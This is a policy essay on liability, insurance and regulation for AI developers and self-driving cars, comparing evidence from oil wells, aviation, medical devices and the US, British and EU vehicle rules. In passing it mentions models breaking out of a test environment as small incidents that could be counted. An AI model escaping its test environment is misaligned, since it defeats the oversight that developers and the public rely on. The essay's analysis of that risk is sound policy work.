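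At a 10 per cent premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a developer worth more than $1 trillion could easily afford. The sum is also small beside the assets such a developer already risks losing, so the policy would add little to the threat of damages. Trout accepts this and expects the main benefits to come from a shared insurer, which could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund and set minimum precautions for companies that are racing each other or are too confident.

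The mutual insurer would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do for similar work. This would carry some of the same risks as having Boeing's employees act for the FAA, though the mutual's members would lose money when a lent engineer overlooked a danger. Trout also concedes that effective private supervision might discourage the government from developing its own expertise.

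### A government indemnity priced by risk

For harm too large for any insurer to cover, Trout proposed in 2024 that the government indemnify developers and charge them a fee for each large training run. If experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.1 per cent, the expected cost would be $10 billion. Developers would pay before training began, so the scheme would not depend on their ability to pay after a disaster. No government could compensate for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would amount to a tax.

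The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would encourage honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of experts put the risk above 1 per cent, but the experts had predicted on average that only 15 per cent would, those who gave that answer would earn more. An expert who believes that enough of the others are honest does best by answering honestly too. A developer would still want a low fee, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

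The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual version, four developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $16 million, while a single developer giving $4 million would attract no additional funding.

Trout prefers a fee announced in advance to Weil's punitive damages, partly because a developer facing punitive damages might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Such a fee does send a clearer signal. However, Trout recommends basing it on computing power, and the sample survey question is only about how dangerous a model trained with a given amount would be. Two developers that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, however different their precautions, much as reactors of equal output once did. To reward care, the experts would have to assess each developer separately,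 which requires the inspections that the survey was meant to make less necessary.

### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, all the other developers would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, shares liability only among companies that contributed to the same model.

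If a developer caused $500 billion of harm and could pay only $100 billion, a competitor that accounted for 30 per cent of the remaining companies' measured risk would owe $120 billion of the shortfall. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, halving it would save that competitor an average of $6 million a year, compared with $7,900 for the owner of a reactor. Because so few companies would share the cost, each would have a strong reason to watch the others. Friedman expects them to exchange safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer, and suggests an antitrust exemption so that they can be sure cooperation is legal.

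Sharing the cost could also make a developer less careful, because its competitors would pay for part of its failure. Friedman's simplest answer is to have them pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. The public already bears the harm that a bankrupt company cannot pay for, and competitors are better placed to object. Friedman doubts that the developer should always have to go bankrupt first, since it might be close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. A law could instead make the competitors' contribution a loan that the developer had to repay.

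The size of the shares is a serious problem. A reactor owner's contribution is capped at a sum it can afford, but a $120 billion bill could bankrupt a careful developer along with the careless one. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, the number of a model's parameters and revenue from AI. These measure size better than care, so a cautious large company could owe more than a reckless small one. The scheme would also work only if victims first won their case against the company that caused the harm and courts could collect from competitors in other countries.

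### What strict liability does to insurance costs

Trout wants strict liability alongside compulsory insurance, but strict liability would also make that insurance more expensive, and customers would eventually pay the extra cost. Geistfeld (2026), a law professor who leads a project on AI liability for the American Law Institute, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that supporters of strict liability overlook this cost.

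Supporters of strict liability argue that AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect, so the companies that sell them should pay for all the injuries they cause. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have health insurance, and that the companies' liability insurance would often cover the same injuries again. Suppose strict liability added $10 a year to the price of a medical chatbot, prevented $4 of injuries per user, and provided each user with $3 of compensation they did not already have. On average, users would be $3 worse off, even though the product was safer. Health insurers can sometimes reclaim their costs from a victim's damages, which reduces the overlap but adds legal expense.

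This argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to a product's own users. Someone who dies in a power cut caused by an AI system may never have bought anything from its developer, and existing policies may exclude the damage. Congress dealt with overlapping cover for nuclear accidents by putting claims under the Price-Anderson Act, and American property and liability policies now exclude such accidents. It could do the same for AI catastrophes. Geistfeld's objection is harder for Logue to answer, because Logue would limit strict liability to physical injuries that companies can insure against, and victims are most likely to have their own insurance for those injuries.

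## What studies of other industries found about accidents

Whether strict liability is worth the higher prices depends on how many accidents it prevents, which Geistfeld and Logue cannot settle by argument. Economists have tried to measure such effects in older industries by studying what happened after a legislature, court or agency changed the rules. These changes were not randomized, unlike the ones Duflo and colleagues tested on Gujarat's auditors, so each study is only as good as its comparison group.

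### Oil producers who could walk away

When an oil well runs dry, its operator must plug it to keep oil and salt water from leaking into the groundwater. In Texas, many small operators went out of business before plugging their wells and left the work to the state. A 2001 law made operators buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays if the operator does not. An operator could cover all its wells with one bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many it had.

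Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared the output of operators that were already insured with that of operators not yet subject to the bond requirement. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The comparison was possible because the state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and operators with different months were similar in size. The paper also used large operators as a comparison, because they could pay for their damage with or without a bond.

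The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows the share of operators that left the industry in each year, counted from March.

| Year | All operators | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (rule takes effect) | 14.9% | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 4.3% |

Among operators that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut production by about 5 per cent when they renewed their licences. They made no similar cut when renewing in other years. Departing operators left about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) attributes the improvement partly to better practice and partly to the departure of small drillers with the worst records, whose production moved to larger companies. Insurers set each driller's premium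 after reviewing its finances and safety history.

The evidence on exits and production is stronger than the evidence on pollution. The rule covered the whole industry within a year, so the figures for wells and violations only compare different periods, and some other change could explain the difference. That is less likely because the large drillers' record stayed flat. Some wells also changed hands just before their operators had to renew, and a transfer to a richer company does not mean the well has been plugged. Because insurers considered wealth as well as safety, the rule probably also drove out some careful operators who had little money.

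Even so, this is the best evidence that Shavell's judgment-proof problem exists outside the models and that compulsory insurance can reduce it. It should apply fairly well to a small company selling a medical chatbot or a delivery robot, because an insurer could cover the company's likely accidents in full. It applies much less to frontier developers. A Texas bond could pay a good part of the cost of plugging a small operator's wells, but the $2 billion policy that Trout proposes would cover only 0.02% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

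### States that limited lawsuits

If liability prevents accidents, one would expect accidents to increase when states restrict it. Two studies of American states found the reverse.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, studied the rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several defendants. Most US states have replaced it with a rule that each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a warehouse owner is 10 per cent responsible for a $1 million accident, and a subcontractor with no insurance and $50,000 in the bank is 90 per cent responsible. Under the old rule, the victim could collect the whole $1 million from the owner and would have little reason to sue the subcontractor. Under the new rule, the owner owes $100,000.

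Carvell and colleagues found that death rates fell for many types of accident after such reforms, although earlier theory had predicted that companies would become less careful. They suggested that once the owner pays only for its own share, it has a reason to bring the subcontractor into court and prove that the subcontractor was mostly to blame. The subcontractor can then lose its $50,000, so it takes more care.

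The explanation fits the figures, but comparisons of accidental deaths across states cannot show that it is correct, because states chose when to reform and often changed several parts of their tort law at once.

Rubin and Shepherd studied the wider set of tort reforms that states adopted between 1981 and 2000, and compared rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle deaths. They associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall, or some 1,200 a year. Caps on damages for pain and suffering and stricter proof for punitive damages were associated with fewer deaths. More deaths were associated with one reform, which ended or weakened the rule that victims can claim full damages even if an insurer has already paid some of the bill.

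The suggested reason is close to Geistfeld's complaint about cost. Lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them, and people who expect less compensation may also be more careful. But all these reforms reduced what defendants could expect to pay, so it is hard to explain with a single theory why one of them had the opposite effect. Total deaths also combine accidents that a company could have prevented with many that involved no company.

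The finding about shared responsibility is the more useful one for AI. If a start-up with few assets modifies a published model and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyers will sue the large company that trained the original model. A rule that lets them leave the start-up out of the suit removes the little deterrence it would otherwise face.

### Old aircraft and their pilots

Small private aircraft provide a clearer test, because Congress changed manufacturers' liability without changing the product. Before 1994, people could sue manufacturers over planes built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of that year ended most claims against manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old.

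Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents. Aircraft reached 18 in different years, so the study could compare those no longer covered by the manufacturer's liability with slightly younger ones that still were. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent once that liability ended, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution. Owners retired older aircraft, flew less at night, and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. Accidents without a mechanical failure, which pilots can do most to prevent, fell notably.

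The manufacturers had built these aircraft long before and no longer controlled them, so the fall in accidents must have come mainly from owners and pilots. Studying older aircraft therefore helps isolate the effect of owners and pilots, but it cannot show whether a company designs its next aircraft less carefully when it knows that its liability will end after 18 years. Part of the improvement also came from people flying less, which is a loss to those who wanted to fly.

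Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, examined the years before the Act, when liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They blame those costs for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new small aircraft. Owners kept flying old ones, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to build planes at home, and homebuilt planes crash more often. It is debatable how much of the fall in sales was due to lawsuits, since fuel prices and interest rates were also high around 1980. But the mechanism is plausible and could apply to self-driving cars. If liability made a safer car too expensive, people would keep driving the cars they have.

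Pilots had unusually good reasons to take more care after the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 limited manufacturers' liability. They could inspect their aircraft, they decided when to fly, and they would be in the crash. A doctor using diagnostic software is not the person who gets hurt, so moving liability from developers to professionals, as Senator Lummis's bill would, might bring a smaller improvement than the aviation figures suggest. Someone in a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack can take no precautions. Congress recognised this difference in the 1994 Act, which still allows claims by people who were not aboard the aircraft.

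### Medical devices that lost their review

Those studies concern liability. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) bears more directly on whether lawsuits can replace approval, because it studies what happened when the FDA relaxed its review of medical devices before sale.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices normally need full premarket approval, Class II devices usually go through the shorter 510(k) review, and most Class I devices need no review. Rogers looked at two kinds of change:

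- 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, such as soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines
- several dozen types that it moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing, mostly in 1996 and 1998

Rogers compared the devices that the FDA moved with three groups: devices with similar earlier records that it never moved, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that it moved only later. The measures of innovation included patents and new products. Rogers measured safety by counting deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events in the FDA's database of incident reports.

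Innovation grew most after moves from Class III to Class II. Compared with the matched devices, patents rose by about 140 per cent, and companies submitted about three more new devices a year for each type, from a baseline of one. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions most. After moves to Class I, patents rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant against the matched devices. Prices of medical procedures using those devices fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

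For devices that moved to Class I, Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40 to 70 per cent lower. For devices that moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers reports no consistent change. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described an earlier draft's results for this group as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

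"No consistent change" may be too reassuring. Compared with the matched devices, Rogers's preferred comparison group, reported hospitalisations rose by a statistically significant three or so a year for each device type, from an average of one every four years. Some of that rise must reflect wider use, since many more products were on sale. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to records of how often doctors used them, too few to correct for wider use. A regulator thinking of relaxing full approval should treat the effect on safety as unknown.

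### Why the Class I devices became safer

Rogers's main explanation is exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, many courts treated FDA clearance of a Class II device as protection against state tort claims. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost both the FDA review and that protection, so it had more reason to prevent injuries.

Two findings support the view that exposure to lawsuits caused the improvement in safety. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which have more to lose in court, as Shavell's theory predicts. And when the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I in 2015, most of them already lacked protection from lawsuits, and Rogers found no detectable change in safety. If competition or new technology had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved again, because the 2015 change brought in even more new companies.

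The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Before the change, each Class I type averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, yet the estimated reduction is 1.77 a year. Reports could not have fallen by that much, so the estimate must reflect a much faster rise in reports about the comparison devices. The database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first devices moved, and Rogers accepts that this probably enlarged the early difference. Other checks support the direction of the main result, however. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, and from about seven years after the change the devices had roughly half as many recalls as similar ones.

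The timing also weakens the liability explanation. *Lohr*, which let patients sue over 510(k) devices, dates from 1996. It would have exposed the first group of companies to lawsuits even if the FDA had kept reviewing their products, and the 1998 group had already lost much of its protection when it moved. The explanation could still hold if courts took some years to apply the ruling fully. But then the improvement may be evidence that lawsuits made devices safer, not that ending the review helped. This matters to a legislature choosing between review and liability, because the study doesn't rule out keeping both.

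Rogers also found that older types of device fared better after the FDA relaxed its rules. On the fitted line, moving a type out of Class III stops making it less safe once the type is about 30 years old, and moving it out of Class II does so at about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, particularly the second, because the link with age was too weak to distinguish from chance in an alternative version of the calculation. The reasoning behind them is still sound, since by the time a product is decades old, engineers know how it fails and can write standards to prevent those failures.

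Lighter review could eventually be reasonable for some AI products, such as software that has looked for the same kind of bleeding in brain scans for many years, has known errors, and has a solvent maker. It would not be reasonable for a new generation of a frontier model. Rogers suggests requiring smaller companies to carry liability insurance when the FDA relaxes a rule, and the evidence from Texas oil wells supports the same requirement.

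### What safety rules cost in new products

Liability lawsuits can discourage useful inventions even when the company sued did nothing wrong. Galasso and Luo (2018), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the aftermath of a failed jaw implant. Its maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but at great expense, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998.

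Patents are a crude measure, and the study does not report how many patients lost a treatment or avoided a bad one. Still, the same thing could easily happen with AI. If a developer could not pay, its victims would seek compensation from the cloud company that ran the model or the firm that supplied the chips. A supplier that feared this might refuse small developers and keep serving large ones.

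Liability can also encourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where malpractice claims were common. Doctors who worry about being sued want safer equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it. By the same logic, hospitals that were liable for mistakes made with AI software would pay more for software that made fewer mistakes.

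Requiring approval before sale also delays access to new products. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the European and American markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. The European Union let companies sell stents on less clinical evidence than the FDA required, so European patients got them earlier and had more to choose from. But European doctors had to learn from experience which stents worked well, while American doctors already had trial results. Grennan and Town weighed the value of that information against the delay and concluded that the American requirements were close to ideal, that Europe would gain from more testing, and that better monitoring after sale would help in both markets.

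The conclusion depends on a model of how doctors choose stents, and stents are only one product. It still usefully qualifies Rogers's figures on innovation, because more new devices help only to the extent that doctors can tell which are good. Hospitals have the same problem when choosing between AI diagnostic tools. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, which have no single use to test in a trial.

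### Accidents that have never happened

These economists could measure the effect of a rule because incidents were frequent enough to count. Texas had 16 abandoned wells a month, and small planes crash every week. The harms were modest, and investigators could usually trace them to a product or a company.

Catastrophes caused by frontier models have no comparable accident record. Suppose six companies built frontier models for ten years and none caused a catastrophe. By the formula for tests without failures, those 60 company-years would rule out only risks above about 5 per cent a year for each company. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, no catastrophe would occur in that period more than half the time. Economists could not tell from such a record whether a liability rule had cut the risk tenfold or had no effect.

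Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as models breaking out of a test environment. But they would have the same problem as Rogers if companies began reporting more incidents just as the law changed. They would also have to assume that whatever prevents small incidents also prevents large ones, which Weil concedes may be false.

Evidence from other industries is most relevant to AI systems whose accidents are common enough to compare. Self-driving cars fit best, because car crashes happen every day and the police record many of them.

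## Self-driving cars in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. No federal agency had to approve its cars before deployment. Britain and the European Union both require approval before a car may drive itself, and they have different rules about who pays when one injures somebody.

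### How often driverless cars crash

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo's crash reports are hard to compare with those of human drivers, because until 2025 federal rules required Waymo to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them.

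Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

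Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and shows 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 per cent figure is close to the 81 per cent that Teoh and colleagues found in the IIHS study, but Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS study's is 1.49. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to its benchmark and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, because it includes any alleged injury.

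Critics object that these comparisons set new cars with expensive sensors against old cars and distracted drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). An earlier study of insurance claims partly answers this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Empty taxis also make the injury figures look better, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside.

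Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would have been about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars drove. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) found one death in federal reports for the year to May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then hit by another car.

Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail for anyone to calculate such rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which needs no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were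 hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. But Jang's method cannot show whether a company's cars crash often, and most of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's. David Harkey, IIHS's president, warned in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

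### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left across a cyclist's path at dusk and causes injuries that cost $2 million in treatment and lost earnings. The night before, the company had sent its whole fleet a software update that makes the cars misjudge the speed of approaching bicycles in poor light.

| | United States | Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | European Union |
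|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the car | No federal body; some states require a permit | The transport secretary | A national authority, whose approval other member states recognise |
| Who pays the cyclist | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or lawsuit | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the maker | Usually the car's insurer, under national liability law |
| Who investigates | Police, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sometimes the National Transportation Safety Board | Police and specialist government inspectors | Police and national authorities |
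| Who can stop the fleet | A state that issued a permit; NHTSA, more slowly, through a recall | The transport secretary | The authority that approved the car; other countries on their own territory |

### The United States: self-certification and lawsuits

In the United States, the maker of a self-driving taxi certifies that it meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests whether software can drive, so federal regulators don't have to assess, for example, how well the car detects cyclists at dusk before it is deployed. Some states fill part of this gap. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, another permit from its utilities regulator to charge passengers, and $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds. Arizona requires little more than the company's own written assurances.

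In the United States, a cyclist injured by a self-driving car can sue the manufacturer, which cannot defend itself merely by pointing to its certification. Under a savings clause in the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". But the Supreme Court found an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda without an airbag and argued that the car should have had one. Federal rules then let makers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, and phased them in over several years. The court ruled five to four against Geier, because regulators wanted a mixture of devices and a verdict requiring airbags would have frustrated that plan.

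*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited this exception. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt, which the rules allowed as an alternative to a lap-and-shoulder belt. The court let her family sue because regulators had given manufacturers this choice mainly because of cost and had no policy of encouraging a variety of belts.

These cases could matter a great deal for self-driving cars. Suppose a future federal standard let makers use either cameras alone or cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The cyclist's claim that the taxi should have had lidar would probably survive if regulators had merely declined to require it, but might fail if they had deliberately kept both designs on the road to see which worked better. No such standard currently exists for a claim to conflict with.

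### What a jury found about Tesla

The best-known verdict so far concerned Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

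In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee, who had already settled with the Benavides family, and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to the Expert Institute, the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share came to $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

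The trial brought out facts that self-certification never would have. The plaintiffs' experts recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it did not have. Jurors heard how Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had described Autopilot to the public, and considered why Tesla had let drivers use it on a road for which it was not designed. They could also hold both the driver, McGee, and the manufacturer responsible. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so its operator would probably bear the whole loss unless the cyclist had been careless too.

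But the case has been slow. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in November Tesla was still asking an appeals court to do so, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). Tesla also says a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If that means three times its own $42.57 million share, the total would fall to about $170 million.

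Regulators got Tesla to change Autopilot before the courts did, but slowly. In December 2023, more than four years after the crash, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. In February 2026 it dropped the Autopilot name to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales in California, after a state judge found the name misleading. Tesla has also settled at least four more lawsuits since the verdict, so the threat of damages has had some effect beyond that case.

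### How California stopped Cruise

A state regulator with the power to withdraw a permit can act much faster. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It considered the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every state, and in November it recalled 950 of them to fix their software. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

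Unlike a plaintiff, the department did not have to prove that a defect had caused a particular injury. It could act to prevent harm it feared from the other cars. Its order applied only in California, but Cruise chose to stop operating elsewhere. In a state that does not require permits, the main remedy is a federal recall. NHTSA can order one, but it first has to investigate and give the company a chance to respond, so most recalls are formally voluntary.

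The suspension did not compensate the injured woman, who reached a private settlement with Cruise. It also depended on honest reporting, and federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills from 2026 would change the American arrangement. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, would require federal safety standards for automated driving by September 2027, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would stop states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of automated driving systems "in whole or in part" (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, 2026). It would also create a national crash database. A January draft required commercial services to report their mileage quarterly,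 which would address one of IIHS's main complaints.

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard, and each manufacturer would then certify, with a written safety case, that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. The manufacturer would take on the driver's legal duties, but FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that the bill leaves liability rules unchanged. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) notes that the committee responsible for car safety left major provisions on automated vehicles out of its own part of the legislation.

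Supporters of overriding state permits have a good argument that a company should not need to satisfy 50 different sets of rules. But if Congress did this before federal standards existed, or without letting NHTSA suspend a fleet at short notice, no regulator could suspend a fleet as California did in 22 days, and an injured cyclist could still sue, but only after the crash.

### Britain: an authorised company and an insurer who pays first

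Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. To pass the "self-driving test", the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Every authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A driver who may have to take over for part of a journey will be immune from prosecution for what the car does while it is driving itself. A taxi with nobody in charge will also need a licensed operator.

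The Act's standard is the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver in the American studies. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human crash rates include drivers who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. A car with 68 per cent fewer crashes than those drivers might still be less safe than a careful and competent driver, and the data do not measure the difference.

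The cyclist's claim would be much simpler in Britain than in the United States. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must pay if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless, although the insurer can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from the maker, and would have a much better chance than the cyclist of proving what the update did. It would need the car's data to prove this, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to such data as one of the most significant unresolved issues.

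The 2018 Act lets an insurer refuse to compensate a car owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but the insurer must still pay an injured cyclist.

The 2024 Act addresses some of the problems in the Cruise case. Government inspectors will investigate accidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and a company that hides safety information from the government commits a crime.

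Much of this is not yet in operation. As of September 2026, the government expected wider use of approved vehicles from 2027 and had yet to make many of the detailed rules. Its consultation on the ten safety principles that will guide authorisation closed on 9 September. In July it made regulations that reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for authorised vehicles (Department for Transport, *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles*, 2026). Companies such as Waymo and Wayve have been testing in London. Someone hit by a car that the government had neither listed nor authorised would have to rely on ordinary motor law, which normally requires the victim to prove that someone was careless.

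London may add its own conditions, because taxi-like services need the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists congestion, accessibility and dealings with emergency services among the matters to consider. Driverless taxis can cause problems in these areas that injury lawsuits would not address.

### The European Union: type approval and product liability

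In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, which covers a design and every vehicle built to it. Under rules adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer must describe where and when the vehicle can drive, analyse the hazards, and prove that it manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's life. The national authority checks this evidence and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. The rules initially allowed no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, a crude version of the trial limits that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

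The rules also include a suggested target of one death in 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death in 250 million miles, which is too rare to test for, so the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's safety case.

Approval of a self-driving car in one EU country allows its sale in all of them, but each member state still decides where driverless services may operate. Germany, for example, requires state approval of the operating area and a human technical supervisor who can shut the vehicle down remotely.

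The cyclist would normally claim directly from the car's insurer, which EU law allows. Whether the cyclist must prove fault depends on the country. In Germany the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, up to a statutory limit. If the car is new enough to be covered by the revised Product Liability Directive, the cyclist, or an insurer seeking its money back, could also pursue the manufacturer. Type approval would not be a defence.

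The EU has no road-accident investigator of its own, so regulators depend on national authorities and mandatory reports from manufacturers for information. If a vehicle type presents a serious risk, a national authority can restrict it and order a recall, and the European Commission can extend the measures to the whole EU. One weakness is that a company can choose which national authority to ask for approval. As in Gujarat, an authority that wants repeat business could become lenient, although the Commission and other countries can challenge its decisions.

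### A fault in every car at once

The three arrangements differ most in how they treat the faulty update that injured the cyclist. Unlike a careless human driver, who endangers people on one road at a time, a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars on the same evening. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both mispredicted where it was heading. During a power cut in San Francisco two years later, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights across the city and the company suspended service.

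American federal law requires no approval for a software update. California makes companies apply again before they extend a service to new areas or higher speeds, but most updates there need no permission. The EU has the strictest rule. Manufacturers need an approved system for managing updates, and must return to the authority before releasing an update that affects what it approved. A company might sincerely believe that a small improvement to bicycle detection has no such effect. Britain has not yet settled many of the details for authorised vehicles.

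Waymo's good record is also limited evidence about the safety of any one update, because its 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. By its published mileage, the fleet now drives nearly 4 million miles and has two or three injury crashes a week. An update that made injury crashes ten times as likely would cause about 26 a week, and the company would notice quickly.

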